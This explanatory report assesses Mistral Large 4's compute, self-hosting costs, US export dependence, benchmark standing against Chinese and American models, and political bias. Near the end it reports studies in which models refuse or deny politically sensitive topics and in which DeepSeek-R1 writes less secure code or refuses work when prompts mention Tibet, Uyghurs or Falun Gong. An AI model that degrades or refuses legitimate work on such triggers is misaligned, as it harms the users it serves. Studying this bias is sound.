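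Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has given a figure of roughly 100,000 GPUs for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 26 times Mistral's fleet. The difference in compute also depends on how fast the GPUs were and how long they ran. If they were as fast as Mistral's, GPT-6 Astra would have taken 13 times as much compute if they ran for one month and 79 times as much if they ran for six. A company may also use part of such a fleet for experiments or for serving customers.

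Chip counts can be misleading. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 GPUs and used only about a quarter more chips for Large 4. But each new chip is about two and a half times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so the whole cluster is more than three times as fast. Still, only very odd assumptions would close a 26-fold gap, and Mistral almost certainly had far less compute than OpenAI.

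### How many chips it takes to run

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Mistral's main version stores each of its 1.05 trillion parameters in one byte, which makes 1.05 terabytes, and the published files come to 1.06 terabytes. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, called the KV cache, which holds intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

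Eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, the usual number in one server, have 2.1 terabytes of memory in total. The model's weights take up about half of that, leaving the rest for the cache. Eight of the older H200s have 1.128 terabytes, which leaves only 68 gigabytes after the weights are loaded. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) calls this a trap. A buyer with H200s needs two full servers.

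Mistral also publishes a compressed version in the NVFP4 format, which stores each number in four bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every group of 16 numbers, an average of 4.5 bits per number. Mistral compresses only the experts, whose roughly 1,030 billion parameters then take up 580 gigabytes. The rest of the model stays at 8 bits and adds about 20 gigabytes, for a total of 600, close to the published 610. Mistral reports no loss of accuracy on the tests it lists. This version runs on four GB300s, the newer Grace Blackwell chips.

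Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, offers a much smaller version that averages less than two bits per parameter and should fit on a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory.

| Version | Size | Average bits per parameter | Hardware | Same next token as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's main version | 1.06 TB | 8 | Eight B300s | (full model) |
| Mistral's NVFP4 version | 610 GB | 4.6 | Four GB300s | Mistral reports no accuracy loss |
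| Unsloth "2-bit" | 378 GB | 2.9 | About 390 GB of memory | 95.6% |
| Unsloth "1-bit" | 233 GB | 1.8 | About 256 GB of memory | 90.6% |

The last column shows how often the compressed model's most likely next token is the same as the full model's, as measured by Unsloth. At 90.6%, the two differ on about one token in eleven. Many of those differences will be harmless, such as "big" for "large", but an agent that writes code for an hour generates tens of thousands of tokens, and one wrong variable name can break a program. The smallest version lets a researcher try the model at home, but a ministry shouldn't plan its services around it without testing.

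The compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 takes up 464 gigabytes and fits on two GB300s, as NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) demonstrates with a pair of desk-side machines. Large 4's compressed version is too big for that pair.

### When self-hosting pays

Mistral's API charges $2.10 per million output tokens and $0.70 per million input tokens, or $0.07 for cached input, which is text its servers have recently processed. Digital Matters calculates that for self-hosting to match the API's output price, a rented server with eight GPUs would have to produce about 17,000 output tokens per second around the clock. That is 1.47 billion tokens a day, which would cost about $3,080 through the API, so the calculation implies a rental price of about $128 an hour, or $16 per GPU.

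The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 161 tokens per second for one stream of text from Mistral's own service, according to KIberblick, and only two of the models in that comparison were faster. A server would have to run about 105 streams at that speed, day and night, to sustain 17,000 tokens per second. To match that weekly output, an organisation that works 50 hours a week would need more than three times as many streams during those hours. Most organisations have far less work than that for a model.

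But $16 per GPU-hour is a high price for anyone who wants a server for years, and a large buyer pays much less. IntuitionLabs reports that Mistral raised $830 million in debt to install 13,800 GB300s, which is about $60,000 per chip. Eight chips at that price cost $480,000, or $330 a day over four years. Electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour adds about $100 a day if each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses as much power as Mistral's did in training. Two engineers at an assumed $150,000 a year each add $820 a day.

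| How the organisation gets its server | Cost per day | Output tokens per day to match the API |
|---|---|---|
| Rents at $128 an hour | $3,080 | 1.47 billion |
| Rents at half that price | $1,540 | 730 million |
| Buys at Mistral's cost per chip, counting only hardware and power | $430 | 205 million |
| Buys on the same terms and employs two engineers | $1,250 | 600 million |

The two purchase rows are optimistic, since a small buyer would pay more per chip and the debt may not cover everything Mistral spent. Even so, the staff cost nearly twice as much as the machine. An organisation that already employs such staff, or runs several servers with the same team, can break even much sooner than a hospital that has to hire them for one server.

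The table also covers only output, while real bills include input. AI agents read far more than they write because they repeatedly go through files and search results. Artificial Analysis publishes a cost per task, which is $2.06 for Large 4. Its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* defines this as the weighted average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index, a combined score over many tests. A server that costs $3,080 a day would therefore have to do about 1,500 such tasks a day, roughly one a minute, to break even. A big software company whose developers use agents all day could plausibly have that much work, but it is unclear whether one server could do it all.

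Small installations can be slow. Nvidia's pair of desk-side machines reached at most 607.8 output tokens per second in total with GLM-5.3, according to PyTorchKR's *GPU 한 장에 안 들어가는 GLM-5.3 753B 모델을 DGX Station 2대에 나눠* (2026), a Korean summary of the tutorial. That peak came with 16 simultaneous requests, and with 32 the total fell to 385. Even at the peak rate, the pair would produce only about $110 worth of output a day at Large 4's prices. Nvidia calls the recipe experimental, and a server with faster links between its chips should do much better per chip. But a rented server would need about seven times the pair's output per GPU to break even.

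So Digital Matters is right that few organisations should run Large 4 themselves to save money. The better reasons are that their data can't leave their premises or that they can't risk losing the model. Owning a copy also partly protects them from price rises. During the preview, Mistral listed output at $4.18 per million tokens but sold it at half price, and it later set the regular price at roughly the discounted level. If the price went back to $4.18, the break-even volumes in the table would halve.

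Large 4 is cheaper to run than GLM-5.3 but more expensive than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the day of the preview, LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called running costs the model's biggest flaw. Mistral reports that the released version uses 30% fewer output tokens than the preview on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Large 4 costs $2.06 per task, compared with $5.01 for GLM-5.3, partly because it needs fewer tokens to finish a job. That is still more than three times the $0.60 per task for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores higher on the same index.

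### Nvidia, AMD and the software in between

Nvidia designs its GPUs in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Buyers can run Large 4 on AMD's GPUs instead, which gives them a second supplier and some bargaining power. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, have verified the main version on AMD's MI350X and offer a 578-gigabyte compressed version made with AMD's tools. However, AMD is also a Californian company and relies on TSMC to make its best chips, so the same American export rules apply.

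Mistral's own compressed version ties customers more closely to Nvidia because it uses the NVFP4 number format. Nvidia describes NVFP4 as native to its Blackwell chips, meaning the hardware can calculate with these numbers directly. On chips without that support, software must first convert the numbers to another format, which loses much of the speed advantage.

Running a model also takes software that connects it to the chips. Anyone can keep and change a copy of vLLM, one such program. But on Nvidia hardware vLLM runs on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, and much of its speed comes from routines tuned for particular chips. The vLLM team and Nvidia jointly wrote the announcement of vLLM's support for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips (vLLM, 2026). If cooperation ended, a European buyer could keep using all of this software, since an installed copy of CUDA runs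 without Nvidia's permission, but the buyer would stop getting security fixes and improvements.

### What American law can reach

The United States can restrict the sale of advanced chips made in Taiwan and shipped straight to France, because its export rules also cover foreign-made products that depend on American technology. The rules still apply after the sale, so a French company that wants to resell a server containing these chips to a customer in another country may need an American licence.

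In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which set how freely each country could buy US AI chips. France, Germany and a few other EU members were among the close allies that could buy them almost freely, while Poland, Portugal and others faced caps. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with the caps. The rule never cut off a European buyer, but it showed that Washington was willing to treat EU countries differently, which gives a Polish ministry more reason than a French one to buy its chips early.

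Many customers also get Mistral's models through American resellers such as Microsoft. If the US ordered these companies to stop serving a certain country or organisation, they would have to comply, even when the model is European. Their customers could move to Mistral's own European service if it had room, but it might not have enough GPUs for a sudden rush of new customers.

Even the free download comes from an American company, Hugging Face, but this is the easiest dependence to remove. The main version takes about two and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, and the licence lets anyone pass copies on. A government that cares about sovereignty could store the weights, vLLM and the required Nvidia software on a few disks for almost nothing, even if it has no plans to run the model.

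### What could stop a running system, and what could stop the next model

Once a customer has the weights, the software and a working server, it takes a lot to stop the system from outside.

| Event | A copy on the customer's own server | Mistral's next model |
|---|---|---|
| The US blocks chip exports to Europe | Runs until chips break and spares run out | Has to come from chips already in Europe |
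| Nvidia stops providing software updates | Runs on the old version, without security fixes | Mistral trains on the old version and has to tune it alone |
| American resellers drop Mistral's models | Runs as before | Mistral has less revenue to pay for it |
| Mistral fails or stops publishing weights | Runs as before | Customers don't get one |

A remote shutdown of the chips themselves would be worse than any of these. In August 2025, Nvidia denied that its GPUs contain a kill switch and argued that they shouldn't have one. Customers can't easily verify the denial, but they can keep the server off the public internet, which makes a remote command much harder to deliver.

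Broken hardware is a more realistic problem, because an embargo could stop customers from buying replacements. Four working B300s have just over a terabyte of memory, so an eight-GPU server that has lost half its chips should still be able to run the compressed version, though for fewer people at a time. With a spare server, an organisation could probably keep Large 4 running for years after an embargo began.

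Mistral couldn't train a competitive successor that way. It needs thousands of chips at once, with fast connections between them, and new ones every few years to keep up with its rivals. On one test of AI agents, the vLLM team measured 7.8 times as much output per GPU from Vera Rubin as from the GB200, an earlier Grace Blackwell chip, at the same responsiveness. This is an early result from a team that includes Nvidia, so it may overstate the gain. But even if the real gain is half as large, a company with only Blackwell chips would have models that still work but cost several times as much to run as its rivals' models.

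Mistral is building up its own stock of chips in the meantime. The 13,800 GB300s are for a data centre near Paris, and IntuitionLabs also reports a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden. In August 2026 Mistral announced further European infrastructure. The data centre near Paris alone would have 3.6 times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4. At the same speed and utilisation, they could do 5 to 7 × 10^25 operations in two months. An American embargo that began after they were installed therefore wouldn't prevent Mistral from training a considerably larger Large 5, but it would affect the model after that.

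These plans make Mistral less dependent on other companies' data centres but more dependent on Nvidia, which is also one of its investors. The same would be true of the EU's planned computing centres if they are filled with American GPUs.

No European company makes a GPU that could replace Nvidia's for training at this scale. SiPearl, a French firm, designs conventional processors for supercomputers, which can work alongside GPUs but are far too slow to replace them. VSORA in France and Axelera AI in the Netherlands design chips for running models. These might one day run a model like Large 4, but someone would first have to adapt the software, and customers would want to see the chips handle a full load. Britain's Graphcore built chips for training, but Japan's SoftBank bought it in 2024.

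A European design wouldn't remove the dependence on Taiwan either, because no European company has a factory for the most advanced chips. Europe does have ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every such factory needs. This gives European governments something to bargain with if Washington threatens to cut off their supply of GPUs. But ASML builds the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate.

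## How does it compare with Chinese and American models?

Large 4 was the best open-weight model from outside China when Mistral released its weights on 29 October 2026. On broad tests, it scored somewhat below the leading Chinese open models and less than half as high as the leading American closed ones. In coding, it was about level with the Chinese models until Moonshot released a much stronger one soon afterwards.

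Mistral's own descriptions sound better than this, partly because they compare Large 4 only with Western models. The launch post describes it as "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe", and Nolan reports the similar claim that it is the best open model built in the West. Both claims were fair at the time but, as Maier points out, they exclude the strongest open models, which come from China.

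### The Intelligence Index

The broadest independent comparison is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model through the same tests under the same conditions. Version 5 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher who keeps a gallery of open models, calculated Large 4's score in each category from the results available on 2 November.

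| Category | What the model has to do | Large 4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Produce documents for simulated business projects, operate office software, answer questions about long PDFs | 40.6 |
| Coding | Change the code of open-source projects, complete tasks by typing commands | 18.9 |
| Science | Do research tasks on a computer, solve hard physics problems | 13.0 |
| General | Answer factual questions without making things up, answer very hard academic questions | 31.7 |

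The average is 26, which is also Large 4's official score. Some tests are much harder than others, so scores in different rows aren't comparable. For example, a 13 in science doesn't mean that Large 4 is three times worse at science than at office work.

According to KIberblick, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on the day of the release with 59 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Among the open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 had 32 each, MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi had 30, and Large 4 had 26. Maier counted Large 4 tenth of 23 models in Artificial Analysis's comparison, and reports that Mistral itself places it behind the leading Chinese open models in its model card.

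So the best Chinese open models were 6 points ahead of Large 4 and 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. For a European buyer in October, the choice between open models made less difference to general ability than the choice between an open model and a closed one.

Some press reports give a score of 38 instead of 26. That figure comes from an older and easier version of the index, which Artificial Analysis still used when *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported the preview's score on 9 October. The ranking was much the same on that version. The preview trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but it was the best model of any kind from outside the United States and China.

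Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a page that compares the company's models, lists the preview at 25 on version 5 of the index. Three more weeks of training therefore added only one point, although Mistral's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests, rose from 28% to 41%. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the index, so a 13-point rise there would by itself add 1.3 points. The extra training seems to have made Large 4 better at programming but not noticeably more capable in general.

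The longer trend is more encouraging for Mistral. Its previous best model on the same page, Mistral Medium 3.5, scores 5, while Large 4 scores 26. That 21-point gain is larger than the gap between Large 4 and the Chinese models that led on 29 October, though those models have kept improving too.

### Four comparisons for coding

Mistral's strongest claim, made in its release post, is that Large 4 is the "best open-weight model for coding." It supports this with four comparisons.

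FrontierCode 2.0 comes from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. The model has to change an existing open-source project, and the grading tries to determine whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. This is stricter than checking that the code runs. In the version that Artificial Analysis uses, a change that fails any essential check scores zero.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether a model can finish a task in a terminal, a window where programmers control a computer by typing commands. One task might be to repair a broken installation. Automated tests then check the result, and the model either passes or fails.

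The Coding Agent Index, also from Artificial Analysis, combines several tests of coding agents, including Terminal-Bench. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model open files, run commands and see the results. Large 4 scored 48%, which Mistral describes as "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, and used 47% fewer tokens per task.

For the last comparison, Mistral commissioned the data company Surge AI to have people judge the code. Graders saw answers from two models side by side, without knowing which model wrote each, and chose the better one.

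| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Prompts where graders preferred Large 4 to this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 31% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.8% | 40% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.3% | 21% | 64% |
| Beam 1.0 | 2.9% | 3% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% | | 22% |

The scores come from Mistral's release post, except for the 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode, which KIberblick added. Large 4 would be first on the FrontierCode chart without that addition. It scores highest among the open models, but less than half as high as Claude Opus 5.5, which is closed.

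Other Western open models were weak competition in October, so Mistral's claim to lead the West in open models didn't depend on choosing a favorable test. Two American examples are Muse Spark Open, which scored 6% on Terminal-Bench, and Reflection AI's Beam 1.0.

### How small changes reorder the open models

The order among the leading open models is much less certain. Artificial Analysis runs 132 FrontierCode tasks, so if Cognition's figures cover the same ones, Large 4's 0.4-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash equals about half a task. On Terminal-Bench, each model attempts 66 tasks three times, so Large 4's one-point lead over GLM-5.3 is about two more successes in 198 attempts. With so few tasks, either model could easily score five points higher or lower on a different set of equally hard ones.

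The Surge results have wider margins, but their reliability depends on the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, the uncertainty is about 10 points either way, so the 56% against DeepSeek could be luck, while the 64% against GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 probably isn't. With 1,000 prompts, all three wins would be solid. The preview had also done well in an earlier round, when professional annotators rated code from 1 to 5. Mistral reported scores of 3.74 for the preview, 3.60 for GLM-5.3, 3.59 for Kimi K3 and 4.22 for Claude Opus 5, which predates the Claude model in the October comparison.

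Human graders may favour code that is easy to follow, a quality that automated tests can miss and that developers value when they have to maintain the code. But graders may also overlook a bug that an automated test would catch, so it is a good sign that Large 4 did well by both methods.

The choice of settings can matter more than the differences between models. Mistral reported that the preview scored 62% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering tasks. That was the top score in Mistral's chart, where, according to Stanciuc, GLM-5.3 scored 61%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57%, Qwen 3.8 Max 51% and Beam 44%. But on DeepSWE's live leaderboard, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored near 69% in their best settings. Mistral's chart did not include Kimi K3.

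Both sets of figures are correct. Mistral's came from Artificial Analysis, which had run the test privately before launching its new harness, while a leaderboard may include runs with other harnesses and more time to reason. Scores from quick settings are more useful to a customer who pays for fast answers, and the highest scores to one who wants the best possible result. But GLM-5.3 gained about eight points from a change of settings, much more than the one-point lead that put Large 4 first.

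On 6 October Mistral reported a Coding Agent Index of 49.8% for the preview, the average of its scores on three tests: 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests answering questions about a body of code, and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench. The released model scored higher on Terminal-Bench, at 41%, but lower on the index, at 48%. If the index still averages the same three tests, the average on the other two must have fallen from about 61% to about 52%. Large 4 probably didn't get that much worse at programming during three weeks of training on it. More likely, the tests or the harness changed when Artificial Analysis launched the public version. Either way, the preview's scores and the released model's shouldn't appear side by side as if they came from the same test.

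A bigger discrepancy appears when the same two coding tests go into the Intelligence Index. Its coding category consists of 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench. With the scores from Mistral's release post, Large 4 would get

0.6 × 19.7 + 0.4 × 41 = 28.2

but Raschka's figure for the category is 18.9. So Large 4 must have done much worse on at least one of the two tests when Artificial Analysis ran them for the Intelligence Index. If it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench there too, its FrontierCode score was only about 4%. If it scored 19.7% on FrontierCode, its Terminal-Bench score was about 18%.

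The most likely cause is again the harness. A model trained with one set of tools can do badly with another, so companies that use Large 4 in their own software can expect similar variation. Rivals may lose points for the same reason, so this doesn't establish that Large 4 ranks lower than Mistral says. It also doesn't explain the model's place in the general ranking, because a coding score of 28.2 would raise Large 4's total only from 26 to 28, still below MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

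### Was it the best open-weight model for coding?

On 29 October, it would have been accurate to call Large 4 one of the two or three best open models for coding. It was first or level with the leader on every coding comparison in Mistral's post, and it used far fewer tokens than GLM-5.3. None of the three Chinese models in the table matched it on every measure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was close on FrontierCode but ten points behind on Terminal-Bench, while GLM-5.3 was close on Terminal-Bench but human graders clearly preferred Large 4. A developer choosing one open model for coding that day could reasonably have picked Large 4.

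Calling Large 4 "best" without qualification was harder to defend. Two of its leads were too small to be meaningful, and the Coding Agent Index was a tie by Mistral's own account. Mistral also left MiMo-V2.6-Pro out of its FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench charts, although that model scored four points higher than Large 4 on the Intelligence Index and appeared in Mistral's chart of security scores. MiMo may be worse at programming than its general score suggests, but the charts don't show whether it is.

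Moonshot announced that it would release Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model by 4 November, six days after the release of Mistral's weights, with a score of 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moonshot reported the score itself, as Mistral often does for its own models. But the 26-point lead over Mistral Large 4 corresponds to about 17 of the 66 tasks, far more than chance or a slightly better harness would normally produce. KIberblick already mentioned Kimi K3.1 Pro the day after Mistral's release.

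Mistral's claim was therefore roughly right for about a week. A bank or ministry may use Mistral's models for years, so the company's rate of improvement is a better guide than one day's ranking to whether it will still be a good supplier in 2028.

### The standings in December 2026

By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model that anyone could download. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, based on Artificial Analysis's scores. Two new closed models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had also come out in November, after Mistral's release.

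Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December and, like Mistral, offered customers an alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

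Ergo scored 65 to Claude Opus 5.5's 85 on Amazon's test, while Large 4 scored 19.7 to Opus 5.5's 46 on FrontierCode. These gaps can't be compared directly, because Amazon's test was clearly easier and gaps look smaller on easier tests. Only results from a shared test can settle whether Ergo is better than Large 4. For now, Mistral's claim to have the best open model in the West is out of date in the sense that Mistral made it before its most serious American competitor existed. Large 4 is still the best open model from Europe.

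Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months Large 4 itself trails the closed models. Calculating one would require knowing when a closed model first reached Large 4's level on the same index. That is hard to establish because version 5 of the index dates from October 2026 and most older models have no score on it. On 2 November, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a version 5 score.

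Large 4 was roughly four months or more behind the best closed models on 3 December, if the best closed models of July were at least as good as Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was presumably the Moonshot model that beat the preview of Large 4 on the old index, and KIberblick was already writing about its published weights on 28 July. The released version of Large 4 scores only one point higher than the preview. The gap is probably larger than four months, since Kimi K3 was itself behind the closed models when it came out.

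The difference between 46% and 19.7% on FrontierCode suggests that a gap of four months or more matters for difficult programming, even if it can seem trivial to an organisation that takes two years to buy software.

### Office work

Mistral sells Large 4 to banks, manufacturers and governments, whose employees mostly don't write code. The closest independent test of their work is the Intelligence Index's knowledge-work category, which has three parts.

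The largest is AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks. The model has to produce finished documents from thousands of files, such as emails, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers. Three AI judges share the grading, checking facts against a list of requirements and comparing the quality of different models' analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by whom they beat.

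AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in simulated office programs, including email, spreadsheets and customer databases. The model earns credit for each goal it achieves but gets zero for the whole task if it breaks something it should have left alone. This rule is sensible because an assistant that updates nine customer records correctly but deletes the tenth can do more harm than good. In the last part, GDP.pdf, the model answers questions about long professional documents and must meet every criterion to pass.

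Large 4 is probably better at long office projects than OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 was at its medium reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis sets the Briefcase scale so that GPT-5.5 at that setting has an Elo of 1000. The index subtracts 500 from the Elo and divides by 2,000, so GPT-5.5 gets 25 points out of 100. If Large 4 had done no better on Briefcase, it would have needed an average of 64% on the other two tests to reach its 40.6 in this category, which is possible but unlikely. GPT-5.5 is an older model, though, and OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-5.6 by June.

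Mistral makes bigger claims for particular professions. Its documentation calls Large 4 state-of-the-art among open-weight models in finance and manufacturing, and the launch post adds law. For finance, Stanciuc gives scores on FinWorkBench, a test of financial work:

- Mistral Large 4 (preview): 67%
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 67%
- GLM-5.3: 65%
- Mistral Medium 3.5: 37%

Mistral reported these figures itself. They support a tie for first place, but they predate DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is a stronger model overall than Large 4. The improvement over Medium 3.5 is more impressive than the ranking, so a bank that tried and rejected Mistral's models earlier in the year should try again.

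A model's general scores may not predict how well it does legal work. Vals AI (2026), an independent testing firm, ran dozens of models on the Legal Agent Benchmark, which was published by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. On 19 November, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest closed models in the world, was in 37th place with 5.00%, just ahead of Beam 1.0, a weak open model, with 4.58%. All the scores in that part of the ranking are multiples of 1/240, so the gap between the two seems to be one attempt out of 240. Fable 5.2 also cost $19.37 per task, while Mercury 3 got the same score for $0.19.

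A law firm can't infer much about Large 4 from a ranking like this or from the model's score of 26 on the Intelligence Index. It would learn more by giving the model twenty old cases and having its own lawyers mark the results.

Mistral also claims to beat closed models at visual grounding, which means finding a described object in an image. A factory could use this to locate a damaged part in a photograph. Maier looked up the result behind the claim and found that Large 4 scored 42% on a test called Dense 200, while GPT-6 Astra scored 41%. He concludes that a one-point difference is weak evidence either way. But Large 4 generally does much worse against leading closed models, so even a tie gives manufacturers a good reason to try it.

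### European languages

A European government might accept a weaker model if it wrote better Polish or Greek. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official EU language, as Franzen also reports. Mistral's documentation describes the model as "natively fluent" in all of them.

Training on a language doesn't guarantee fluency in it. Models have far more English text to learn from than Maltese or Estonian, and a model can handle simple Estonian well but make mistakes in a legal letter. Mistral says that "a significant share" of the training data was multilingual, which doesn't specify how much was in any particular language.

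The Intelligence Index can't settle the question because it is mainly in English. Even the documents in GDP.pdf go through text recognition set to English. Artificial Analysis tests languages separately, using about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages. Six of these are official EU languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The EU has 24, so the test leaves out 18, including Polish, Dutch, Greek and Romanian. It measures whether a model understands a question and knows the answer, so a model could do well and still write stiff or ungrammatical letters.

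No independent scores for Large 4 in European languages seem to exist yet, even for the six that the test covers. This is surprising, because language is one of the few areas where a European model might beat a Chinese model that scores higher overall. Chinese developers also train on many languages, so Mistral may not have an advantage. If it does, it is unclear whether the advantage would be larger in French or in languages with fewer speakers.

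A ministry can compare the models itself before it buys any hardware. It could take 200 real letters from the public, remove the personal details, and use a hosted service to have Large 4 and a Chinese model each draft a reply. Officials who write such replies for a living would then choose the better draft without knowing which model wrote it. If they preferred Large 4 in 60% of cases, it would very probably be better at writing these replies, but a 53% preference could easily be due to chance.

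## What does a European model add if Chinese weights can run in Europe too?

A bank that downloads GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3.1 Pro gets most of what Mistral promises to users of Large 4. No foreign company or government can switch off its copy, the bank's data stay on its own machines, and all three models beat Large 4 on broad tests. If the bank would rather avoid Chinese weights, it can download Amazon's Ergo. So if holding the weights is enough to make a customer sovereign, the customer can do that with a better model than Large 4.

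Mistral partly accepts that sovereign AI can include Chinese weights. In August, Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) announced that the company would host other developers' open models, starting with the Chinese GLM-5.2, under the same regional controls and service commitments as its own. The Irish site TechCentral.ie expected customers to use Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM-5.2 for complex coding. It is hard for Mistral to argue that sovereignty requires European weights while it sells Chinese ones as part of "sovereign AI".

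The Chinese models' lead may be smaller on unfamiliar work. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the American leaders. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, ran an evaluation that included private tests and put the model about eight months behind. The Chinese lead over Large 4 comes from independent tests, but a buyer with unusual work still has reason to try both Large 4 and the Chinese models.

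### What European organisations already run

Many European organisations have already decided that Chinese weights are acceptable. In *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, Marchandon reports that executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software firm ChapsVision told Reuters in June 2026 that they use a mix of American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on any one supplier. According to the standfirst of Ducellier (2026), *IA : « Les modèles chinois s'affirment comme des alternatives »*, Chinese models account for over half of all tokens used worldwide and have won over France's "sovereign" providers too.

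Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, an investigation in a French newsletter, names many of the users and hosts:

- The London-based digital bank Revolut has its engineers' code written by GLM, on its own servers.
- OVHcloud, Scaleway, IONOS and Deutsche Telekom offer Chinese models to their cloud customers.
- The university computing centre in Göttingen, whose AI service has German federal funding, offers DeepSeek and six versions of Alibaba's Qwen.
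- The Swiss companies Proton and Infomaniak run their assistants partly on Qwen.

The Italian host Regolo sells a "DeepSeek European sovereign API". None of this shows how much these models are used, or whether anyone tested them first. But Mistral has to persuade buyers who can choose a Chinese model from the same catalogue, often from the same European host.

### Political bias

Running a Chinese model in Europe keeps the data away from China and prevents anyone in Beijing from tampering with the connection. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an American commentary that favours restricting some Chinese models, concedes both points. It objects that a locally hosted model still carries what its developer taught it, including the Chinese Communist Party's version of history.

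CAISI measures this by asking politically sensitive questions and recording what share of the party's talking points the answers agree with. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of today's Kimi models, and found about 26% agreement in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. On these results, most European users would rarely notice the problem.

Mendès France got much worse results than CAISI in October 2026, when he collected 4,409 answers in French, English and Chinese on subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. GLM, hosted by Mistral, gave propaganda or refused to answer 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English. Qwen 3.5, hosted by OVHcloud, did so 77% of the time in English and 44% in French. He counts refusals as failures, whereas CAISI counts agreement with talking points, so his 47% and CAISI's 7% aren't directly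 comparable. His figures cover only topics chosen because they are sensitive in Beijing, so they don't show how GLM handles routine tasks such as processing invoices.

Mistral's models did badly on some of the same questions. Asked in Chinese about the internment camps in Xinjiang, Mistral Medium said "no" or denied that the camps exist in 69 of 70 answers. American models did so in 2 of 138. Mistral Medium never did so in French or English, but it gave only ten answers in those languages. In Chinese, Large 4 refused to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute about Tiananmen, and sometimes cited Chinese law as the reason.

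Anyone who holds the weights can try to correct a bias. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions it had refused, and published the result. Infomaniak says it adds instructions, filters and checks against other sources to Qwen. Its assistant answered correctly in the few tests Mendès France ran.

Political bias is a good reason for a school, a newspaper or a public information service to choose Large 4 over a somewhat stronger Chinese model, as long as the work is in European languages. Few of them have staff who could retrain GLM to remove the bias and confirm that the retraining worked. A bank that summarises loan files can ignore the bias.

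### Insecure code and hijacked agents

A bias can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, running it from the raw weights. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another AI model graded the security of the code. On a sample of 85 answers, that grader was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

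The share of vulnerable programs rose from 19% with no description to 27.2% when the description was of an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each description was used for 250 programs, so the difference is probably about 20 programs, and chance alone could easily produce one or two gaps that large among 121 descriptions. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong all made the code less secure. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. Western models almost never refused these requests.

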